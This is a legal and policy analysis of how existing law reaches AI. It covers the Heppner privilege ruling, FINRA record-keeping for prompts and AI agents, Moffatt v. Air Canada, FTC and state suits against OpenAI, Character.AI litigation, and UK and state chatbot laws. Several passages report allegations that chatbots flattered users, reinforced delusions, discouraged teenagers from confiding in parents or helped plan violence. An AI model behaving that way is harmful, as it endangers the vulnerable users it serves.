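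On February 17, 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained why he had rejected Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege over his exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

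The judge also refused protection under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, because Heppner had acted on his own. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court did protect AI-assisted work product. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) cautions that *Heppner* does not mean using AI automatically waives privilege, since the judge applied ordinary principles to particular facts.

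The opinion doesn't support Diamond and Sheridan's suggestion that privilege could be lost only if humans could view the exchange. Heppner would have lost on the first ground even if nobody at Anthropic could read it. On confidentiality, the judge relied on what the policy permitted, without finding that anyone had read the exchange.

Rakoff considered the argument that writing prompts is more like using a word processor than communicating. He replied that this would not help Heppner, because using a word processor is not privileged either. He therefore did not need to decide whether a prompt is a communication. Although he calls the exchanges "communications" throughout, that does not settle whether they are communications under Rule 17a-4.

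The record rule determines whether a firm has to keep a document, and privilege determines whether an opponent may read it. *Heppner* matters to brokers because a firm that archives its employees' prompts may have to hand them over in an investigation or lawsuit, including prompts in which an employee repeated a lawyer's advice to a public chatbot. That gives firms a motive to keep as few prompts as the rules allow.

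### Meeting notes written by software

A broker who discusses bonds with a customer by telephone usually has no record to keep except the memorandum of any order. If an AI note-taker joins the call, it also produces a transcript and a summary.

SIFMA wants to exclude both, along with closed captions, because the rules left out oral communications. This makes sense for captions, which only help people follow what they are hearing, but less sense for a summary that the broker emails to colleagues. The firm would have to keep that email if the broker had written the summary, and it would be strange to drop that duty because software wrote it. SIFMA's draft may go further, because it excludes "electronic or digitally created" summaries of oral communications, which could cover notes that a broker types.

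As with chatbot prompts, it is unclear whether firms must keep a transcript that stays in the meeting software, since nobody has sent it to anyone. Requiring firms to keep these transcripts would give examiners a fuller record of conversations they have never been able to read. It might also lead firms to turn off the note-taker, which would leave examiners without any transcripts.

Summaries can also be wrong. If a customer says "don't sell the bonds yet" and the summary reads "customer wants to sell the bonds", the mistake could become the main evidence of what the customer wanted. The firm might catch the mistake by checking a transcript, although transcription software can also get words wrong. A firm that kept only the summary would have no way to check.

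### Agents that act without sending a message

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little or no human involvement, can do a broker's business without writing to anyone. When a human broker texts the trading desk to sell a customer's bonds, the firm keeps the text and a memorandum of the order. If an agent reviews the customer's account and enters the sale directly, the firm still has to make the order memorandum. But there may be no message recording why the sale happened, and so nothing to keep under a rule that covers messages based on their content.

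A KPMG survey in June 2026 found that 51% of banks were piloting AI agents, according to Saurack. Goldman Sachs is building agents with Anthropic for trade accounting and for vetting new clients. Morgan Stanley planned to test assistants that would talk to wealth-management clients at any hour but not make portfolio decisions on their own. BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with a login and a human manager. If one of them emails a human colleague about a trade, the bank's brokerage business must keep the email as it would any other internal message. If two digital employees message each other, the current rule might well cover the exchange, but SIFMA's version would not.

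FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, advises firms to monitor prompts and replies, which "may include" storing logs of both and tracking which version of a model they used and when. For agents, it lists questions to consider, such as how to track their actions and decisions and where a human should check them. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA was much more specific about monitoring than a year earlier and discussed agents for the first time.

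FINRA's 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, continues in this direction. For AI agents, FINRA suggested detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's members told it they used generative AI, twice the share of the year before.

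These suggestions are advice, so a firm does not break a rule just by not keeping a prompt log. But the supervision rule requires a reasonably designed system, and a firm without a log would struggle to show that its system was reasonable after an AI agent made a bad trade. The advice could become examiners' standard for what is reasonable, without a vote or public comment.

Whether the duty comes from supervision or from Rule 17a-4 also affects how firms store chatbot logs. A firm that keeps the logs only for troubleshooting can choose when to delete them, but if they are records under the rule, it must keep them for at least three years and meet the SEC's storage conditions.

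The SEC has offered brokers less guidance on AI agents than FINRA has. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins how the agency viewed brokerage and investment advice provided through agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They raised the accountability of both AI developers and brokers. In October, the SEC included AI threats in its examination plans for the next year (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). Many firms may be unprepared for those examinations, because few had clear policies on human oversight of AI in August, according to Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*.

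The SEC's planned amendment on "business as such" may not settle the question about prompts, because defining that phrase, however well, would leave open whether an employee who types into a chatbot has sent a communication. A rule about messages would also not cover an AI agent that sells bonds without writing to anyone.

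## Consumer protection and liability law applied to public chatbots

In May 2024 FINRA told brokers they were responsible for what their chatbots told customers. Three months earlier, a small-claims tribunal in Canada had held an airline responsible for its chatbot under the ordinary law of misrepresentation, which applies to any business that gives its customers wrong information.

### A chatbot's advice on a funeral fare

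Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could get a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,640.36 Canadian dollars for two one-way tickets and applied for the reduced fare six days after buying the first, but Air Canada refused.

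In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline did not accept late applications, and its own staff had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading |
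| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

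He awarded Moffatt the difference between the price paid and the estimated bereavement fare, which he calculated as $650.88. With interest and fees, the total came to $812.02. The tribunal made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favor, so the difference should have been $670.88.

A commentary on Barry Sookman's legal blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in an email to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem only superficially. Both descriptions seem right. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, and Air Canada made the case easier by relying on contract terms it never produced. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. That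 question matters because many chatbots now display a warning that they can make mistakes.

The facts were also unusually simple. Anyone could check the chatbot's answer against Air Canada's written policy, and Moffatt could count the loss in dollars. It is much harder to show that a general-purpose chatbot gave negligent advice about a symptom or a family quarrel.

### The ban on unfair or deceptive practices

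In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for a customer to lose money and sue, as Moffatt had to. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test depends on the technology, so the FTC could apply both to AI without reinterpreting their wording.

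In April 2023 the FTC and three other federal agencies said in a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems. FTC chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

The FTC followed this in September 2024 with cases against five companies, which it called Operation AI Comply. Three concerned deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of fraud, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. These four cases hardly extended the law, since a false promise about a product is deceptive whatever the product is.

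The fifth case did test the law's limits. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce a detailed customer review from minimal input. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's "likely only use" was to deceive, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled in December 2024 and agreed not to offer any service that generates reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman the next month.

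On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled its settlement with Rytr. This was its first step under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had told it to review past orders that burdened AI innovation (Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why the FTC's new leadership thought the case was wrong from the start. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The 2024 complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr. The FTC also found that the complaint did not adequately allege substantial injury, which an unfairness claim requires.

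That criticism of the evidence is convincing, and investigators could perhaps have answered it by finding fake reviews that customers had posted. Ferguson's broader argument, that the same theory would make pencil and typewriter makers liable, is weaker because those tools do not invent the details of a customer's experience.

The reversal left the FTC's power as broad as before but changed how the agency would use that power. The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that lie about what their AI can do, but it would not treat a general-purpose tool as illegal merely because a customer might misuse it. A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually faces only an order and risks civil penalties if it then disobeys, so cancelling the order also removes the risk of those penalties.

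The Federal Trade Commission has kept some interest in chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test these chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from users' attention. It used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing, so the inquiry did not itself require any company to change its product.

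President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 sought a single national policy on AI. It told the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. Alston Privacy's *FTC Consent Order* discusses the executive order alongside the Rytr reversal.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Every state bans deceptive practices, and most let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies about chatbots holding sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). A second bipartisan letter in December demanded stronger safeguards.

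Florida sued first, filing against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit has ten counts and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). It combines the state's deceptive-practices statute with public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers public health or safety.

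Florida's deception claim compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's performance. OpenAI told parents that the chatbot was safe for teenagers and promoted it for managing health care and running a 2,000-acre farm. Florida alleges that these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT could be wrong, and cites an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. Florida also blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicides and using a memory feature, switched on by default, to simulate a personal connection with users.

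Deception needs less new law than the other theory, because a court can judge what OpenAI said about its product without deciding what a chatbot is. OpenAI can still dispute whether individual statements were deceptive. A court might well treat Altman's "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" as sales talk that no reasonable person takes literally, but a specific assurance to parents is harder to excuse that way.

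Public nuisance is a riskier claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Florida's courts don't have to follow that ruling, but OpenAI can make the same argument.

OpenAI also tried to move the case to federal court. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, and in September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

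On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that this led users to trust it even when it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

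OpenAI replied that it had age-specific protections that many competitors lacked, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as wanting policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would help OpenAI oppose an order for further changes, but it would not excuse earlier false advertising. In October the watchdog Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

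The states have reason to think such suits can succeed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, and it promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, while only nine had sued OpenAI by October. The Meta settlement also illustrates OpenAI's complaint, because its safety terms applied only to Meta.

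### Whether a chatbot is a product

Families have also sued chatbot companies over what their chatbots wrote, whereas the wiretap suits over website chat concern who else received the conversation. The best-known ruling in the family cases depended partly on whether the chatbot was a product.

A company that sells a defective product can face strict liability, which means an injured person need not prove that the company was careless. American courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods and been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because the contents of a book are not a product. It said aeronautical charts were different, and other courts had treated them as products, because pilots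 use them like a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its designers intended.

A chatbot conveys ideas, as a book does, but it is also a tool that can have defects. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Garcia sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from the ideas or expression in it.

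That distinction works for a missing age check but is hard to apply to the model. For example, a model's tendency to agree with users comes from training, which looks like design, but it appears only in the words the model writes. A court that treats the tendency as design may have to decide how a safely designed chatbot should have answered a particular message. If the court treats it as expression, much of what the states and families object to falls outside product law.

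Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count as speech. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before an appeals court could review the question.

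The company's argument deserves a fuller answer than it got. People can have a strong interest in reading a chatbot's answers, and a state that could punish any answer it disliked would have a lot of power over what they learn. But even if the output is speech, it is not absolutely protected. Courts can penalize deceptive advertising, and a requirement to check users' ages is not obviously aimed at suppressing any idea.

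OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued it in a California state court that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility, blaming misuse of ChatGPT, and says that the chatbot urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If both figures are accurate, the case may depend on whether repeated referrals were an adequate response to the flagged messages.

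In October 2026, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment did not shield OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm before anyone sues, but its duties depend on the type of service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act against services that let users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or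 databases, and it can't generate pornographic content.

The Act covers a chatbot that searches the web before giving a dangerous answer about self-harm, but not one that gives the same answer from its training alone. Like the American definition of an autodialer, the Act's categories depend on how the equipment works, even though the harm is the same.

Even the authorities were unclear about the scope of the Online Safety Act. In November 2025, the chair of a House of Commons committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether it covered generative AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. In early 2026, Ofcom began investigating the social network X over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

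In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government instead preferred a power to extend the Act by regulation. Baroness Kidron, who proposed the Lords' amendments, objected that the government's version did not define a chatbot, covered only illegal content and left a child harmed by a chatbot with "nowhere to turn", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

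The government got its power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, and ministers can use it to reduce the risk from illegal content or from the use of AI to commit serious offences (Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*). Because the power is so broad, the law should not depend on whether a chatbot searches the web, but Parliament has also left most of the decisions to ministers. Kidron's objection about legal but harmful content still applies.

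On December 8, 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power, covering chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act for a user. DCMS, the department responsible for media and online safety, announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that ministers would lay regulations in Parliament in 2027. Providers would then have to assess the risk of their service generating illegal material and act to reduce it. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

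### Companion-chatbot laws in New York and California

New York and California did not extend an older safety law. They wrote new statutes for chatbots that simulate a relationship, and both exclude ordinary customer-service bots, so neither would have helped Moffatt. Each law adds something that a lawsuit under existing law could not easily provide, as would the British plan:

| Law | Main duties | What it adds |
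|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service; state at the start of an interaction, and every three hours if it continues, that the user is not talking to a human | A duty toward every user before anyone is hurt, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that the attorney general can seek without finding a victim |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human; take measures against sexual content for them | Public information about safeguards, yearly reports to the state on crisis referrals from July 2027, and at least $1,000 per violation for an injured user |
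| United Kingdom, regulations expected in 2027 | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | A regulator that can investigate a company's precautions without a complaint from an injured person |

California's minimum payment matters because a person distressed by a chatbot may find it hard to put a dollar amount on the injury. Moffatt, by contrast, had to show a financial loss, and the damages covered only the estimated difference in fares.

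Both states define companion chatbots by what they do. California's definition covers a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. ChatGPT may well qualify when its memory is on, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. This approach is sensible, but companies will probably argue about where an assistant becomes a companion. California's extra protections for children apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so companies have a reason not to ask users their age.

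The reminders may help less than the other requirements. Garcia alleges that Character.AI harmed her son even though it already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. A duty to detect and respond to suicidal messages addresses the danger more directly. California's reports will show how often companies made crisis referrals, though a high number could mean either good detection or many users in distress.

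## How long each extension took

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect about three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The SEC needed more than 25 years to replace the storage rule it had written around optical disks. People describe both delays as the law catching up with technology, but in New York legislators wrote something new, while the SEC repaired something old. Four dates for each medium make the delays easier to compare:

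- when businesses commonly used it;
- when an official body first stated that an existing rule covered it;
- when a regulator first imposed a significant penalty, meaning here at least $1 million, chiefly for failures involving that medium;
- when somebody amended the rule's text to deal with it.

| Medium | Common business use | First official statement | First significant penalty | Amendment of the text |
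|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email in finance | By May 1996 | February 5, 1997 | December 3, 2002 | Supervision rules, December 31, 1997; record rule, never |
| Instant messaging in finance | By early 2003 | March 5, 2003 | None | Record rule, never |
| Social media in finance | Between 2005 and 2010 | January 2010 | None | Supervision rules, February 4, 2013; record rule, never |
| Texting apps in finance | By July 2015 | April 25, 2017 | December 17, 2021 | Record rule, never |
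| Generative AI in finance | Between late 2022 and 2026 | May 10, 2024 (customer chatbots); June 27, 2024 (all uses) | None | None; FINRA proposal pending |
| Telemarketing texts | By 2003 | 2003 | None counted; recipients sue | 2024 |
| Debt-collection email | Late 1990s | None needed, since the 1977 Act covers "any medium" | No clear case | November 2021 |
| Government email | Mid-1980s | By January 1989 | No power to fine | 2014 |

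### Dating the start

Nearly every date in the column on business use is a judgment. For email, the latest defensible date is May 1996, because firms were worried about storage costs by then. The SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (1997) also described brokers as already using email for business. The true date is probably some years earlier, since White House staff had email in the mid-1980s.

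AOL released its instant messenger in 1997, and many brokerages had banned instant messaging by the middle of 2003, presumably because some employees were using it. FINRA cited Pew Research Center surveys in which 7% of American adults used social media in 2005 and 65% in 2015, though these figures don't measure business use.

The evidence for texting is better. In late 2014, according to Pew figures that FINRA quoted, 64% of adults owned a smartphone, and 97% of smartphone owners in a separate sample had texted during the study period. Multiplying the two gives about 62% of adults texting on smartphones. The date for business use comes from the CFTC's case against JPMorgan, which went back to July 2015.

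It is hardest to say when generative AI came into common use. ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, but only a quarter of FINRA's members reported using generative AI in 2026. If a quarter of firms counts as common use, FINRA made its statement about two years before the technology became common. For every other medium in finance, officials made their statements after firms had started using it.

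The dates for telemarketing and debt collection are rough guesses about when marketers and collectors took up the medium.

### The gaps

The lengths below are rounded to the nearest month where both exact dates are available.

| Gap | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: statement to fines | February 5, 1997 | December 3, 2002 | 5 years 10 months |
| Texting apps: statement to JPMorgan penalty | April 25, 2017 | December 17, 2021 | 4 years 8 months |
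| Generative AI: ChatGPT's release to Notice 24-09 | November 30, 2022 | June 27, 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| Storage of records: rule to replacement | February 1997 | October 2022 | 25 years 8 months |
| Telemarketing texts: statement to amendment | 2003 | 2024 | 21 years |
| Government email: court ruling to amendment | 1993 | 2014 | 21 years |
| Electronic delivery to investors: guidance to proposed rule | 1995 | July 2026 | 31 years |

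### Statements are getting faster, perhaps only once

The wait for an official statement appears to have been shrinking steadily, partly because the starting dates are of two kinds. The wait for ChatGPT is measured from the day of its release, while the wait for texting is measured from a time when bankers were already using it for work.

The pattern looks different if each wait is measured from the release of a well-known product. AOL's messenger came out in 1997, and the New York Stock Exchange sent its members a memo on instant messaging nearly six years later. The memo was dated March 5, 2003, four months before the NASD's notice, according to InternetNews' *NASD Ups Instant Messaging Ante*. Facebook started in 2004, and FINRA issued its social media notice about six years later, in January 2010. WhatsApp dates from 2009, and FINRA's notice on texting and chat apps followed about eight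 years later, on April 25, 2017, according to K&L Gates' *Social Media Update* (2017). After ChatGPT's release, FINRA took 17 months to publish its first answers about customer chatbots and 19 months to issue a notice. The waits did not shorten steadily, since the first three lasted six to eight years and only the last was short.

Part of the explanation is that agency staff can write a statement without a vote on new text, and by 2024 FINRA had two decades of its own notices to copy. A statement is also easier to write when it adds nothing new. FINRA said its 2017 notice was not intended to alter earlier guidance, and it described its AI notice in similar terms.

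The storage rule is a rare case in which a staff letter and a formal SEC rule did much the same thing. The staff's letter allowing optical disks is dated June 18, 1993, and the SEC adopted the matching rule in February 1997, more than three and a half years later.

### Penalties wait for an accident

The two big penalties in finance came 5 years 10 months and 4 years 8 months after the statements they enforced. The second gap is shorter, but two cases are too few to show a trend, and the length of the second depends on which statement it is measured from. FINRA had already applied the content test to personal phones in an August 2011 notice, more than ten years before the JPMorgan penalty.

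How long the extension took also depends on which cases count as significant. The SEC fined a small brokerage $100,000 over missing texts in September 2020, 15 months before it fined JPMorgan. JD Supra's *SEC Fines Broker-Dealer $100,000 for Failing to Retain Text Messages* describes a similar but smaller case. The firm restricted business texting, and its employees certified every year that they complied, but people in management and compliance knew they did not. The SEC found out when it subpoenaed the firm for messages.

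These cases usually begin when investigators want a message for some other reason and find it missing, because a missing message leaves no trace in the files an examiner reads. The SEC (2002) found the missing emails this way. The wait for a penalty therefore measures how long it took investigators to find that messages were missing. There is no reason for that wait to get shorter as regulators gain experience, unless they search for missing messages, as the SEC did when it began its sweep in September 2021.

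Before the WhatsApp cases, no penalty imposed chiefly over instant messaging reached $1 million. NASD's *Disciplinary Actions* (2007) reports that Block Orders Execution, a New York firm, paid $11,000 for lacking a system that could adequately retain and retrieve its brokers' instant messages. Terra Nova, a Chicago brokerage, paid $400,000, but mostly for improper payments benefiting hedge fund managers, according to Finextra's *Finra fines Terra Nova $400,000 over improper payments*.

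The blank in the table could mean that enforcement was lax, or that firms complied because the messages ran through office computers, where software could capture them. InternetNews reported that one vendor, IMlogic, was promoting such software as soon as the NASD issued its notice. No equally simple product was available for bankers' own phones.

Delays can also continue after the first penalties. The New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm fined Wachovia $600,000 in September 2006 for email failures that ran from 1999 to April 2006, according to Network Computing's *Regulators Rip Records Managers*. Those failures continued for more than three years after the 2002 fines.

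### Amendments wait for a place on the agenda

The SEC does not appear to be amending its own rules any faster. The SIA, then the brokers' trade group, asked the agency to modernize the storage rule in February 2003 (SIA 2003), and the SEC did so in October 2022, almost 20 years later. Nearly all the delay came before the SEC proposed the change, which it adopted less than a year after proposing it.

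Guidance may have lengthened the wait for a rule change, because each interpretation that relaxed the rule, in 2003 and 2019, removed some of the pressure to rewrite its text. Electronic delivery followed the same pattern. *How SEC's e-delivery rule could cut paperwork, costs for advisors* (Williams, 2026) describes the proposed rule as replacing a "decades-old guidance-based framework". By the time the SEC proposed it, most investors no longer preferred paper delivery, as the agency acknowledged in a passage quoted in *Regulation E-Delivery* (Baker and Erroll, 2026).

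An amendment also has to compete with the commissioners' other priorities. The SEC's 2026 agenda has nearly 40 items, by Sidley's count, and most are labeled "deregulatory" under an executive order that tells agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one. Clarifying "business as such" fits that agenda, but extending the duty to employees' chatbot prompts would not. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, suggests that some at the SEC may also resist SIFMA's request because the agency finished revising the same rule in 2022.

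Large penalties help move a rule change up the agenda. The compliance specialist Amy Lynch told ThinkAdvisor that the planned clarification came from lessons learned in the off-channel cases, and SIFMA (2025) also based its request on what those settlements had exposed. If that is right, regulators change the text only after enforcement of the old wording has cost somebody influential a lot of money.

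Self-regulatory organizations have been quicker. The SEC approved new supervision rules for email less than 11 months after its 1997 release. FINRA took three years to write its social media guidance into its rules. Since February 2013, those rules have let firms supervise posts in interactive forums as they do correspondence, without approving each one first. These changes were narrow, the industry mostly wanted them, and they were not held up by work on crypto assets and executive pay.

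A rule can go a long time without an amendment and still work. Regulators fined banks over WhatsApp under the record rule, which has never been amended to mention email. Waiting does harm when the old rule requires something impossible or pointless, as the storage rule did, or when two duties conflict, as they did for debt collectors leaving voicemails.

### The pacing problem

The belief that law falls behind technology is now usually called the "pacing problem," a label from Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011). Marchant argues there that many laws are written as if the world were static, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower. The sociologist William Ogburn had called the wider phenomenon "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922), using as an example the decades between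 the spread of dangerous machinery and laws to compensate injured workers. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while law changes incrementally.

The dates support him on amendments, where gaps of 20 years or more are common, but not on statements, at least for brokers, because FINRA addressed generative AI before most of its members used it. Bennett Moses's distinction between kinds of legal problem helps explain the difference, since a notice can settle doubt about what a word covers but cannot replace an outdated requirement.

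But the table makes regulators look faster than they were, because it includes only media they eventually covered. A fair comparison would also include ordinary telephone calls, where the gap has not closed. Brokers were already trading by telephone when the SEC adopted its record rule in 1939, and 87 years later firms still don't have to keep calls that nobody recorded. The table also has only eight rows, and five come from a single industry in which the same two or three bodies wrote almost all the statements, so those five are far from independent.

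The measure has another weakness, which affects AI most. It treats an extension as finished when an official first says that the old rule applies, even if the statement leaves the difficult part open. FINRA's 2024 notice on AI counted as the end point although it did not settle whether firms must keep employees' prompts, and the SEC's 1997 release on email counted although it did not define "business as such".

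In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time people understand those effects. The quick statements on AI came at the early stage, and FINRA could make one then because it said so little. Firms are now deciding for themselves which prompts to save, and any later rule will have to fit the systems they build.

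## Existing law and the developers of frontier AI

FINRA could respond to chatbots quickly because brokers already had a regulator, a membership they could lose and a rule that covered their messages. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have no such regulator in the United States. Governing Anthropic, OpenAI or Google under existing law means applying rules that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

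### Six duties and the nearest existing rules

People who want frontier AI developers regulated mostly ask for the same six things. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and report serious incidents. They would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would limit how they use their strongest models internally, where outsiders cannot see. An independent auditor would check all this, and some authority could halt a company that failed to meet these requirements.

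| Duty | Nearest existing US law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Medical device law | Makers of software meant to diagnose or treat illness | The use the maker intends | Food and Drug Administration |
| Incident reports | SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents | Companies with publicly traded shares | An incident that matters to investors | SEC |
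| Security of weights | Export controls | Anyone sending controlled technology abroad | A place on the control list, or a notice from the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Limits on internal use | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Everyone | Intentional access to a computer without authorization | Federal investigators who suspect a crime |
| Outside audit | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | Public companies and their accountants | Yearly financial statements | A board under the SEC inspects the accountants |
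| Power to halt | FTC Act and state consumer law | Businesses that deal with consumers | A deceptive or unfair practice | FTC or state attorney general |

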